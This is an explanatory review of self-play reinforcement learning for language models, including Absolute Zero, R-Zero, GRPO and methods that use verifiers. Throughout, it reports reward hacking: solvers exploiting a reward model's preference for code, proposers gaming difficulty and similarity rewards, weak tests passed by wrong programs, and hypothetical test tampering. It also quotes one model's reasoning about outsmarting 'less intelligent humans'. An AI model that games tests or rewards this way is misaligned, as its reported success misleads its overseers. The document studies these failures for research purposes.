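# Language models that train themselves as proposer, solver and judge

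## The three roles, and what it means to check an answer

Developers train a large language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text, most of which people wrote. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, and one of its main tools is reinforcement learning. The model produces a response, a scoring procedure gives the response a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward responses more likely. This requires tasks and a way to score attempts at them, but no example answers to copy. In self-play, one model, acting in different roles or as separate copies, writes the tasks, answers them and may also grade the answers when no fixed rule can score them.

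Researchers turned to self-play mainly because they expect human-written material to run short. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that the effort of assembling good questions with correct answers may soon become unsustainable. More speculatively, they worry that a system that had surpassed people would learn little from human tasks. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the human material a small model could do without. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on tasks it wrote itself, and compared the result with the same model trained on an existing set of instructions. Against the original model, the version trained on its own tasks won 40.6% of comparisons and the version trained on existing instructions won 40.9%, while an unchanged model would win about a third. In this experiment,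 the model's own tasks worked almost as well as the existing instructions, but the scoring still came from a separate reward model that others had already trained.

Self-play is much older than language models. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traces it back to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959. Its best-known success is DeepMind's AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). AlphaZero started from random play, with no knowledge of chess beyond the rules. After nine hours and 44 million games against itself, it played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess engine, and lost none. The same algorithm learned shogi and Go, but each game needed a new network. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi cannot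 play Go well. In all three games, the rules determined the position after each move, when the game was over and how the final position was scored. A request for advice comes with no such rules for scoring the answer. The rules of Go also limit the opponent to legal moves, so a position that is hard to win is hard for a legitimate reason, whereas a language model that sets tasks can make them hard by making them senseless.

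### One task round the loop

The proposer, which some papers call the Challenger or the Conjecturer, writes tasks, and the solver answers them. The judge is a learned model that scores answers or tasks, and it can be wrong. A checker replaces the judge when a fixed procedure can decide whether an answer is correct, for example by running code or comparing the answer with a known one.

After 500 training iterations, the proposer in Kuba and colleagues' paper wrote a question about how a Montessori classroom typically differs from a traditional one in student-led project work. Suppose the solver writes four answers, and the judge reads each one with the question and scores them 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 out of 1. The training algorithm then makes answers like the best one more likely and answers like the worst one less likely. The same scores determine the proposer's reward. A common difficulty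 reward is 1 minus the average score, here 1 - 0.6 = 0.4, so the proposer gets a higher reward for questions on which the solver does worse. Training updates both roles, and if all goes well, the next round begins with a slightly better solver and a proposer slightly better at finding questions the solver struggles with.

The same weights can serve several roles, with only the prompt changing. Kuba and colleagues use one model as both proposer and solver, and *Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one model as proposer, solver and judge. The later tasks that Kuba and colleagues print show the pressure toward difficulty. One task, generated after 1,000 iterations, was to give instructions for building a working submarine that dives to 100 metres on a 12-litre scuba tank of air. Another, generated after 1,500, was to create a new programming language, a cross between Python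 and Haskell, in under 1,000 characters. Both are harder than the question about classrooms, but the submarine task probably has no good answer.

### How scores become an update

The algorithm that most of these methods use for the update is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier practice trained a second network, often as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect on each task. GRPO drops that network, samples a group of answers to the same task and uses the group's own average as the expectation. Each answer then gets an advantage:

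advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The four scores above have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.14, computed by dividing by four. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) uses the same convention. The advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training raises the probability of the first answer and lowers that of the last, and the two average answers don't push the model in either direction. A further penalty keeps the model from moving too far from a reference copy of itself.

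If all four answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the solver learns nothing from the task. With a checker that marks answers only right or wrong, this happens whenever all attempts pass or all fail. Bay and Yearick show that for such rewards the standard deviation sets the size of the whole update. With k correct answers out of G, it equals √(k(G − k))/G, which is largest for an even split and zero for a unanimous group. A solver that succeeds on a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in a group about two-thirds of the time. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous on a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates. *DAPO* (2025) samples extra tasks and discards those on which the attempts all passed or all failed. In self-play, the difficulty reward can make such tasks less common in the first place by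 steering the proposer toward tasks that the solver sometimes gets right, provided that this reward is zero for tasks on which every attempt fails.

Graded scores from a judge seldom tie exactly, but small differences between them can cause a different problem. Scores of 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59 yield the same advantages as 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores. If a difference of 0.01 is only noise in the judge, GRPO trains on it as strongly as on a real difference of 0.2.

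A judge can also pick the better of two answers without scoring either. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each answer has a hidden score r and that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)). This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so equal scores give 50% and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%.

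Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the Bradley-Terry model to train on preferences without fitting a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, scores an answer by dividing its probability under the model being trained by its probability under a fixed reference model, then taking the logarithm and multiplying by a constant. Putting these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that training can reduce directly, by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The effect is strongest on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. A person or a judge must still choose the better answer in each pair.

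### What a judge has to decide

How much rests on the judge depends on what anyone in the loop can know about the right answer.

Some answers can be checked by a rule. Lean, a language for formal mathematics, can check a proof, and unit tests can check a program. These tasks don't need a judge of correctness, though rules differ in what they guarantee. Unit tests cover only some inputs, so a wrong program can pass, and Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, warn that a solver may learn to pass the tests rather than do the task. They instead used Verus, a system that proves a program correct for every input its specification permits. On one set of 274 problems, their model solved 65.6% at the first attempt when it also trained on specifications written by a proposer, against 34.5% when it trained on the original problems alone. Verus never accepts a program that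 breaks its specification, but it can reject a correct one. They therefore trained only on accepted programs and avoided methods like GRPO, which would have penalised the solver for correct programs that Verus rejected. A judge would still have to decide whether the tests or the specification express what the task's author meant. For example, if a specification requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

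Other tasks come with a known answer, which a checker can compare with the solver's response. The comparison can allow for differences in form. Zhao and colleagues compare values in Python, so two sets with the same members in a different order count as equal. When the answer is a sentence, exact matching no longer works, and a judge has to decide whether the response means the same as the known answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a language model for such comparisons. A judge can often make them without being able to solve the problem itself.

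The judge's work is much harder when a correct answer exists but nobody has it, as is normal for a mathematics problem that a proposer has just invented. A reference-free judge sees only the task and the solver's answer, and must decide whether the answer is right. It has to work out the solution itself or find an error in the solver's, so its ability in the subject limits the accuracy of the reward. If it is a copy of the solver, it probably shares some of the solver's misconceptions. The most important measure is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts, because each acceptance rewards the solver for a mistake. Some methods instead sample many answers and treat the most common one, called a pseudo-label, as correct. This vote offers no protection against an error that most of the samples share. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu,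 Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that self-play on language tasks often stalls early or even makes models worse. One cause it gives is that a loop with no outside guidance amplifies the biases a model already has.

Essays and advice have no single correct answer, so a judge needs some standard for rating a response or choosing the better of two. Many methods use a rubric, a list of written criteria. In the set-up that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, a language model answers yes or no on each criterion, and the weighted answers combine into a reward between 0 and 1, with negative weights for faults. A rubric for the classroom question might give credit for describing both kinds of school fairly and deduct it for advice that ignores the child's age. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a drawback of rubrics, which is that they depend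 strongly on the quality of the verifier. That quality is also awkward to measure. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares candidate judges with the majority vote of a reference panel, so "accuracy" there means agreement with other graders rather than with a fact.

One task can mix these situations. If a task asks for a letter of under 200 words that gives the date of a meeting, a program can check the length and the date, but there is much about the letter that it cannot check. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* therefore labels each criterion separately, uses fixed procedures to check those about values such as times, lists or expressions, and uses a language model to judge the rest.

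### Judging answers and judging tasks

A proposer's tasks also need to be judged on whether they are sound, meaning clear and solvable, and whether they are worth setting. Researchers sometimes judge the task and the answer together. Kuba and colleagues found that some of their runs degenerated into "adversarial nonsense". In one common pattern, the solver answered most requests with Python code because that experiment's reward model happened to give code higher scores. This is reward hacking, raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. To address this, they added a seven-point quality score to the rewards of both the proposer and the solver. Two of the points concern the instruction and five concern the response, but none explicitly covers whether the response is true.

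Fixed rules can partly establish whether a task is sound. Wilf and colleagues run each proposed specification through a version of Verus that ignores the program and tests only whether the specification is valid. It is harder to write a rule for whether a valid task is worth setting, and the clearest evidence of this comes from theorem proving, where answers can be checked without a judge.

Bailey and colleagues had a model attempt 3,323 formal mathematics problems. For each problem still unsolved, a proposer wrote a related and simpler theorem, the solver attempted both, and Lean checked every proof. The proposer's reward was the product of two numbers. The first was a difficulty reward, which was zero if no attempt succeeded or if the theorem was among the easiest 30%. The second was a score from a judge called the Guide, based on how relevant the theorem was to the unsolved problem and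 how cleanly it was stated. The Guide was a copy of the starting model whose weights stayed fixed while the other roles trained.

Without the Guide, the proposer drifted toward theorems whose conclusions were long chains of alternatives joined by "or". Over 80% of its theorems eventually had such conclusions, compared with fewer than 10% of the original problems, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The proposer produced more theorems that the solver could prove and train on, but the solver made slower progress on the target problems. The proofs were all correct, so the problem was the proposer's choice of theorems.

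The Guide had a modest effect on final performance. The researchers project that the solver would eventually solve 67.1% of the problems with the Guide and 65.5% without it, and they advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. Tying each new theorem to an unsolved problem seems to have mattered more, since self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning when they removed both that link and the Guide. The Guide's standards also came partly from the researchers, who had read through the theorems from a long trial run and reworded its instructions to mark down the flaws they saw.

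Remedies other than a judge are also possible. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) address the same drift toward artificially complex theorems by proposing a mathematical measure of diversity for the proposer to increase. *CompassPlay* (2026), which works on the same 3,323 problems, compares the change a proposed theorem would make in the solver with the change a verified proof would make, and rewards the proposer according to how closely the two match. That comparison requires a verified proof, which a question about Montessori classrooms does not have.

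## Absolute Zero, where running the code decides what is correct

A model that writes its own tasks usually has no answer key for them. Absolute Zero, which Zhao and colleagues published in May 2025, avoids this problem by limiting the model to tasks about short Python programs, where running the program supplies the answer. One model is both proposer and solver, and a Python interpreter checks the answers.

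Each task starts from a program, an input and the resulting output. Suppose the program adds up the even numbers in a list, the input is [1, 2, 4] and the output is 6. In a deduction task, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output. In an abduction task, it sees the program and the output and has to find an input that produces it. The list [6] would work as well as [1, 2, 4], so the checker runs the program on the solver's input and compares only the outputs. In an induction task, the solver sees half of a set of input-output pairs, along with a short message about the program, and has to write the program. The checker tests the solver's program on the other half, so a program that merely lists the visible pairs will fail.

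For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The reference answer is therefore correct even when the proposer could not have solved the task. For induction, the proposer takes a program from an earlier task and writes new inputs and the message, and Python again computes the outputs.

### Which tasks get in

Before a task can enter the training pool, its program has to run without an error and return something. The filter rejects programs that use certain packages, such as sys and shutil, because they could harm the system running the program. It also runs each program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ, since a task with a random output has no single right answer. This check takes little compute, but a program that gives a different output once in a hundred runs would usually pass.

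*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a similar loop depends on this filter. The solver predicted program outputs, and execution decided which answers were correct. With the filter, accuracy rose from about 14% to 71%. Without it, accuracy fell to 0.2% because the pool filled with programs whose output depended on random ordering, side effects or how Python displays decimals. When the filter stayed in place but a vote among the solver's own answers replaced execution as the check on them, accuracy still reached 67%.

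Absolute Zero itself might collapse less severely, because the proposer's reward in this experiment was 1 minus the solver's success rate. A task with an unpredictable output, which the solver could never get right, therefore earned the maximum. Even correct verdicts are of little use on such tasks, because the tasks have no stable answer. In a small artificial language where every program has one definite output, removing the filter left a solver scored by execution near its starting accuracy.

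### The proposer's reward

Zhao and colleagues set the proposer's reward to zero in the two extreme cases. If s is the solve rate, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, then

reward = 1 − s when 0 < s < 1, and 0 when s = 0 or s = 1

A task with a solve rate of 0.25 earns 0.75, and one with a solve rate of 0.5 earns 0.5. Tasks with a solve rate of 0 or 1 earn nothing. Without the exception at 0, impossible tasks would earn the most. Proposals that fail the filter receive a penalty.

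The proposer's reward formula favours the hardest tasks that the solver ever gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. If the solver succeeds once in eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.875. Slightly easier tasks have a higher expected reward only because the proposer earns nothing when all eight attempts fail.

### What the training achieved

The main model started from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, an open model with seven billion parameters. Its average score across coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4 without any human-written training tasks. This was 1.8 points higher than the best model of the same family trained on problems people had selected. However, most of the models trained on such problems had trained on either code or mathematics, and a model that is fairly good at both has an advantage when the scores are averaged. On coding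 alone, the main model led by 0.3 points. On mathematics alone, it scored 39.1, while the best rival trained on mathematics scored 45.8.

Training only on programs raised the model's mathematics score by 15.2 points, whereas models trained on human-selected coding problems gained an average of 0.65. Overall gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points at three billion parameters to 10.2 at seven billion and 13.2 at fourteen billion. Llama-3.1-8B, which started from a much lower level, gained only 3.2.

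The proposer's reward seems to have contributed little to these results. Zhao and colleagues trained one version only as a solver and prompted it for new tasks. It averaged 45.4, against 46.8 for the full method on the same starting model. Removing the examples of earlier tasks shown to the proposer lowered the average more, by 3.0 points. *CompassPlay* repeated the solver-only comparison on a different set of benchmarks. Training the proposer on the difficulty reward raised the coding average from 55.0 to 56.9 and barely changed the mathematics average, which went from 48.0 to 47.7, although the solver-only version was run only once.

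In both experiments, the two roles share weights, so the proposer changes as the solver learns, even when it isn't trained to propose. Bailey and colleagues used separate models for the two roles. When they froze the proposer, the solver soon learned what it could from an unchanging supply of theorems and then stalled. A proposer probably needs to change during training, but the evidence that it needs a difficulty reward is weaker.

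Zhao and colleagues also report several failures. To make the tasks gradually harder, they asked the proposer to build new programs out of earlier ones, but it often wrote a program that just returned the earlier program's result, so the new task was no harder. Some programs contained global variables that gave away the answer, yet performance dropped when the researchers removed them. It also dropped when they removed comments, which they say can act as hints from the proposer and make some otherwise impossible tasks solvable.

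In another failure, the Llama model's reasoning included a passage about aiming "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", which the researchers called an "uh-oh moment". The checker scores only the format and the final answer, so the reward did not discourage such reasoning.

### From tests to proofs

Induction tasks have the same weakness as unit tests because the checker tries the solver's program on only a few inputs. Wilf and colleagues give the example of a task to decide whether a number is prime, where the only test uses the number 3. The program `return n == 3` passes, although it is wrong for every other prime.

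Their method, called Propose, Solve, Verify (December 2025), has the proposer write a formal specification instead. A specification states which inputs are allowed and what must be true of the output for every allowed input. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, the specification requires the list to contain at least one number, and the result to be at least as large as every number in the list and equal to one of them. Without that last requirement, a program could satisfy the specification by returning some enormous number every time.

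Verus, the checker, translates the program and its specification into logical statements and tries to prove them automatically. It usually needs help, so the solver also writes intermediate claims, for example that after each step of a loop the stored value is the largest number seen so far. A successful proof covers every allowed input, but Verus can still reject a correct program. A theorem that Henry Rice proved in 1953 implies that every general tool of this kind must either reject some correct programs or accept some incorrect ones.

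The proposer in this method learns from examples in its prompt, without a reward. It sees earlier specifications labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible according to the solver's success, then writes new ones at a requested level. This controls difficulty only loosely, since the solver succeeded on 55% of attempts at specifications meant to be easy and on 36% at those meant to be hard.

The gains also appeared on problems outside the collection the proposer built on. On 78 programming problems from another collection, the model solved 25.3% on the first attempt. A version trained without new specifications solved 11.0%, and AlphaVerus, an earlier method that relies on prompting, solved 6.5%. On a further 85 problems, the three solved 16.2%, 11.0% and 7.2%, respectively.

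Wilf and colleagues then trained on every solution the model produced, whether or not Verus had accepted it. Success on the two collections fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, no better overall than training without new specifications. The proposer's extra tasks therefore helped only when the answers were reliably checked. The experiment compares formal verification with no check at all, so it does not show how much of the gain good unit tests would have preserved.

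### Correct tasks that teach nothing

Even a perfect checker can't establish whether a task was worth solving. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) analyze this problem most clearly in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to put bugs into real software projects and then repair them. The proposer breaks the code, for example by deleting parts of it, and hides the damage by removing or weakening tests that would reveal it. The solver receives the original versions of those tests to describe what the code should do. Running the code confirms that the tests pass on the original code, that some fail once the bug is in place and that every changed file contributes to the bug.

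With this method, the model gained 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It consistently scored higher than the same model trained on issue descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. However, according to an argument in an appendix, a sufficiently capable proposer could earn full reward while the solver learned nothing useful.

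For a valid bug, the proposer receives a reward of 1 − 1.8s, where s is the solver's success rate, if the solver sometimes succeeds, and −0.8 if it always or never does. This is the Absolute Zero reward multiplied by 1.8 and lowered by 0.8, so the two have the same optimum. If each of eight attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the average Absolute Zero reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, where the second term accounts for the chance that all eight fail. This is largest when p is about 0.26. The proposer therefore does best with tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time, and the reward does not depend on why the solver fails on the rest.

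The crudest way to hit that target is to write a test that passes at random with a probability of 0.26. Improving the solver would not change its success rate on such a test. Running the test twice would reveal the randomness, but the proposer could avoid this by calculating the result from the text of the solver's code. Each program would then get the same result every time, while different attempts would still pass or fail arbitrarily. If the proposer could not change the tests, it could put a random fault in the software itself and scramble the surrounding code until the solver could not find the fault.

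Another strategy needs no tampering and would also work in Absolute Zero. Suppose long multiplication is difficult for the solver. The proposer can set multiplication problems and adjust the number of digits until the solver succeeds on a quarter of them. Every task is valid, and Python scores every answer correctly. When the solver improves, the proposer adds digits, and the solver keeps practising little besides multiplication until it can't improve further. The proposer could also chain ordinary tasks together. If the solver has a 63% chance on each of three independent tasks, it has a 25% chance of getting all three right.

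Wei and colleagues present these strategies as theoretical, and a proposer may not discover them in practice. In their experiments, a model simply asked to insert bugs settled on trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the solver learned less from these than from bugs made by deleting larger pieces of code. The theorems full of "or" that Bailey and colleagues found match the theory more closely, since the solver could prove them but they did little to help it with the problems it was meant to solve.

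As a remedy, Wei and colleagues suggest basing tasks on a large and varied body of real code, keeping the proposer close to its original instructions and stopping well before it has fully optimised its reward. Further self-play could bring the proposer closer to a strategy that produces tasks the solver learns nothing from, whereas in chess or Go it brings a program closer to perfect play. They also found that the difficulty reward, the part of the reward that such strategies exploit, helped only slightly. A proposer rewarded solely for producing valid bugs did almost as well, perhaps because a solve rate estimated from eight attempts is too noisy to learn much from.

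### Rewarding useful tasks

One alternative is to add a judge that rates only the tasks, as Bailey and colleagues did with the Guide. The Guide's mistakes can steer the proposer toward poor theorems, but they cannot make a false proof count as correct. The starting model gave the Guide's ratings in a usable format only 54.7% of the time, so the researchers first trained it on 2,048 examples made with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini.

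*CompassPlay* (September 2026) uses a measurement instead of a judge. Two tasks with the same solve rate earn the same difficulty reward, even if one would help the solver with its real goal and the other would not. To tell them apart, the method takes a proposed task with a verified solution and calculates the gradient, which shows how each of the solver's weights affects its error on that solution. It does the same for a set of reference solutions that represent the goal. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

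reward = (g_task · g_reference) / (|g_task| |g_reference|)

The reward is 1 if training on the task would move the weights in the same direction as training on the reference solutions, 0 if the two directions are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. For a small training step, the dot product in the numerator approximates how much training on the task would reduce the error on the reference solutions. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients keeps a task from scoring highly just because its gradient is large. As in Absolute Zero, only tasks that the solver sometimes gets right can earn this reward.

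In the coding experiment, the model trained only on programming tasks, but the goal was mathematics, and the reward relied on a small amount of outside material, the solutions to 32 existing problems, as its reference. Compared with the difficulty reward, the new reward raised average accuracy from 56.9% to 58.4% on coding and from 47.7% to 50.4% on mathematics. The mathematics gain is uncertain because results under the new reward had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across three runs. Calculating gradients also increased the time for a full run from 71 to 95 GPU-hours. When both methods were limited to 69 GPU-hours, the new reward led by about one point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

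In theorem proving, the proposer could game the new reward by copying. Its prompt contained a theorem that the solver had already proved, and that proof served as the reference. The easiest way to match the proof's gradient was to propose the same theorem again. By the 75th round of training, 96% of the theorems eligible for reward were near-copies of the ones in the prompt, and many differed only in their names. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed from the prompt's theorem brought copying below 0.5%.

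With that correction, the solver took 93 rounds to prove as many theorems as it had proved in 150 rounds under the difficulty reward, which saved 40% of the computing time. By round 150, it had proved 2,031 of the 3,323 theorems, compared with 2,010 under the difficulty reward, so most of the benefit in theorem proving was speed. These results come from one run of each method.

### Checking long tasks in parts

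Tasks that take many steps create further problems. An agent in a simulated house might have to find a cup, wash it and put it on a shelf. A proposer that has not explored the house might set this task when there is no cup. If the checker tests only the final result, an agent that finds and washes the cup but doesn't put it on the shelf scores zero, the same as an agent that does nothing.

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) deals with both problems by having the proposer act before it finishes writing the task. The proposer explores the environment, announces a task and then carries it out, marking subtasks as it completes them. The system saves the environment's state at each marked point and at the end, and uses these saved states as the answer key. Because the proposer has reached each state, the solver can reach them too.

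The solver starts from the same initial state and sees only the task description. It earns 1 if its final state matches the proposer's. Otherwise, it earns the fraction of subtask states it reached along the way, so completing two subtasks out of three earns 0.67. Partial credit helps most on tasks the solver never finishes. With a pass-or-fail reward, failed attempts all earn 0, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. Suppose a task has two subtasks, and a failed attempt completes neither, one or both with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With partial credit, the chance that eight failed attempts all earn the same reward is 0.5⁸ + 0.3⁸ + 0.2⁸, or about 0.4%.

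The proposer's difficulty reward is 1 − |2s − 1|, where s is the solver's success rate. The reward peaks at 1 when the solver succeeds half the time and falls to 0.5 when it succeeds a quarter of the time. The proposer also receives a bonus for each subtask, which might lead it to pad tasks with pointless steps. A filter rejects tasks with repeated subtasks. Liu and colleagues found that a larger share of the proposer's actions contributed to the final task with subtasks than without them.

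On AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps, a 30-billion-parameter model went from completing 25.2% of tasks to 59.7%, compared with 62.7% when it trained on human-written tasks. A smaller model rose from 17.1% to 85.1% on household tasks, compared with 95.7% when it trained on human-written tasks. On simulated science tasks, it rose from 7.0% to 42.9%, compared with 49.6% with human-written tasks.

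Both parts of the method seem to matter. When the proposer wrote its tasks without acting first, the solver completed 29.5% of tasks on AppWorld. Letting the proposer act first raised this to 45.8%, and adding subtasks raised it to 59.7%. Adding subtasks changed both the tasks and the solver's reward, so the experiment does not show how much of that gain came from partial credit.

Comparing the saved states can show only whether the solver reached the same state as the proposer. The filter requires every app or object named in the description to appear in the proposer's actions, but it does not require the description to mention every relevant change the proposer made. A solver could therefore follow an incomplete description faithfully and still fail the check.

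## R-Zero, where agreement among answers stands in for a checker

Absolute Zero can check its own tasks because they are all about programs, which an interpreter can run. An interpreter can't run a mathematics problem written in ordinary language, so *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, August 2025, revised February 2026) uses a vote instead. The solver answers each question several times, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.

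### One round of training

R-Zero starts with two copies of the same base model, one as proposer and one as solver, and trains them in turn. The solver's weights stay fixed while the proposer trains. The proposer's prompt asks for a new competition problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve, and the solver answers each problem ten times. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the proposer's difficulty reward is

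reward = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

This is Explorer-Zero's formula, which peaks when p is 0.5, but here p measures only whether the answers agree with each other.

A repetition penalty discourages the proposer from repeating questions. The method compares the wording of questions in a batch using BLEU, a score for overlapping sequences of words, and groups similar ones. It then subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward of every question in that group, setting any negative result to zero.

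After five steps of this training, the proposer is frozen and writes 8,000 questions. The solver again answers each one ten times, and a filter keeps the questions on which three to seven answers match the most common one. The solver trains on these for 15 steps, earning a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 for any other, and then the next round begins.

Suppose the proposer asks how many positive divisors 360 has. Since 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, the answer is 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. Six of the solver's ten answers are 24, so p = 0.6 and the difficulty reward is 0.8. If 16 of the 128 questions in the batch have similar wording, the penalty is 0.125 and the proposer's reward is 0.675. The question passes the filter with the pseudo-label 24. During training, the solver answers it five more times. If three of those answers are 24, GRPO gives each of the three an advantage of +0.82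 and each of the other two an advantage of −1.22.

Now suppose the solver often leaves out the factor of 5, so six of the ten answers are 12 and two are 24. The rewards are the same, but the pseudo-label is 12, and training makes the correct answer less likely.

### What the training achieved

Three rounds of training raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.9, and Qwen3-8B-Base's from 48.6 to 53.7. Two models derived from Llama gained less, with OctoThinker-3B rising from 26.6 to 29.3 and OctoThinker-8B from 36.4 to 38.5. All four models also improved on general reasoning benchmarks, by 2.5 to 11.3 points, although they trained on mathematical questions.

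Training the proposer helped more clearly than in Absolute Zero, at least for one model. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the solver trained by the full method scored 4.9 points higher in mathematics than one trained on questions from an untrained proposer. With the other three models, the gain was 1.5 to 1.8 points. On the 4B model, removing the repetition penalty lowered the score by 3.3 points, and removing the filter lowered it by 1.7.

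Further rounds brought smaller gains and then losses. The table gives the mathematics averages of four Qwen3 models by size, along with the share of the 4B model's pseudo-labels that were right. (The third-round averages differ slightly from the main results above.)

| Rounds completed | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | Correct pseudo-labels, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.8 | 32.7 | 42.6 | 48.6 | – |
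| 1 | 27.4 | 39.2 | 48.1 | 52.4 | 71.0% |
| 2 | 27.2 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 53.2 | 56.2% |
| 3 | 25.1 | 37.0 | 49.1 | 53.6 | 48.8% |
| 4 | 25.2 | 38.3 | 46.5 | – | 42.2% |

The 4B model made most of its progress in the first round and dropped 2.6 points in the fourth. The smallest model peaked after one round.

### Why the labels get worse

Huang and colleagues measured the accuracy of the pseudo-labels against answers from Google's Gemini. Measured against GPT-4o's answers on a different sample of questions, accuracy fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. The two measurements differ by 14 points by the third round, so the true level is uncertain, but both show a steady fall. The questions also got harder, as the solver from the end of the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly and 47% of the third round's.

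The fall happens because R-Zero rewards the proposer for questions that leave the solver uncertain. When the solver reliably gets a question right, its answers all agree and the proposer gets no reward. Training on a question also makes the solver's answers to similar ones more uniform, so those stop earning a reward too. The proposer has to move on to questions that still split the vote, where the most common answer has less support and is more likely to be wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar link on existing benchmarks, where the share of wrong majorities rises sharply on harder questions.

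Drawing more answers does not solve this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates errors due to chance, when a small sample happens to favour an answer that the model does not usually give, from errors due to bias, when the model's usual answer is wrong. Larger samples remove only the errors due to chance. If a solver picks the right one of two options 40% of the time, a majority vote is right about 25% of the time with 11 answers and about 2% of the time with 101. Even a unanimous vote can be wrong. In *Tempo-Zero* (2026), which trains models on questions about videos and computes the true answers by running programs, a 4B model chose the same wrong option all eight times on 21.3% of questions.

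*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out that GRPO also gives weak majorities extra influence. When a share f of the answers match the pseudo-label, each of them gets an advantage of √((1 − f)/f). This is 1.53 when three answers in ten match and 0.65 when seven do, so GRPO reinforces each matching answer more strongly when the label has less support. The paper proposes rewarding a majority answer only when the votes are sharply concentrated on it. R-Zero's filter, by contrast, discards every question on which more than seven answers in ten agree.

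A question can also split the vote because it has no answer, for example when a condition is missing. Unlike Absolute Zero, R-Zero cannot withhold the reward from such questions, because the vote measures only agreement. Huang and colleagues expected the filter to remove many bad questions, reasoning that they produce scattered answers. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Questioning the Questions* by having OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol judge samples of R-Zero's questions. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Among fifth-round questions that had passed the filter, it was 27.6%. The filter probably lowered the share because it removes the questions with the most agreement, most of which are likely to be valid.

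Li and colleagues also tested whether invalid questions harm the solver. They trained one model on 1,273 questions, of which 507 were invalid, and another on the same set with those 507 repaired. The first model averaged 46.5 on the seven benchmarks and the second 49.9.

The repetition penalty had a similar weakness. By the fifth round, three types of problem made up 59.5% of the sampled training questions. BLEU compares only wording and split the most common type into 22 groups, each with a small penalty.

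Wrong labels may not fully explain the decline. The 0.6B model began to get worse when 70.6% of its labels were right, while the 4B model was still improving at 48.8%. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-made data also narrows what a model produces. Using one model to both write and answer the questions made the decline faster. In that setup, 63.4% of first-round labels were right, compared with 71.0% for separate models, and the mathematics average fell from the second round on.

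### How a vote collapses

A solver can reach perfect agreement by giving the same answer to every question. Models that train for long enough on a majority vote sometimes learn to do this.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) studied majority voting without a proposer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on existing mathematics problems, ignoring the known answers and rewarding the model for matching the majority answer among its own 32 attempts at each problem. On two collections of problems, its peak accuracy was about the same as that of a model trained on the true answers. On a harder collection of 17,398 problems, its accuracy on separate tests rose for 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on true answers kept improving. The reward jumped as accuracy fell. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by almost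 the same final answer to every problem.

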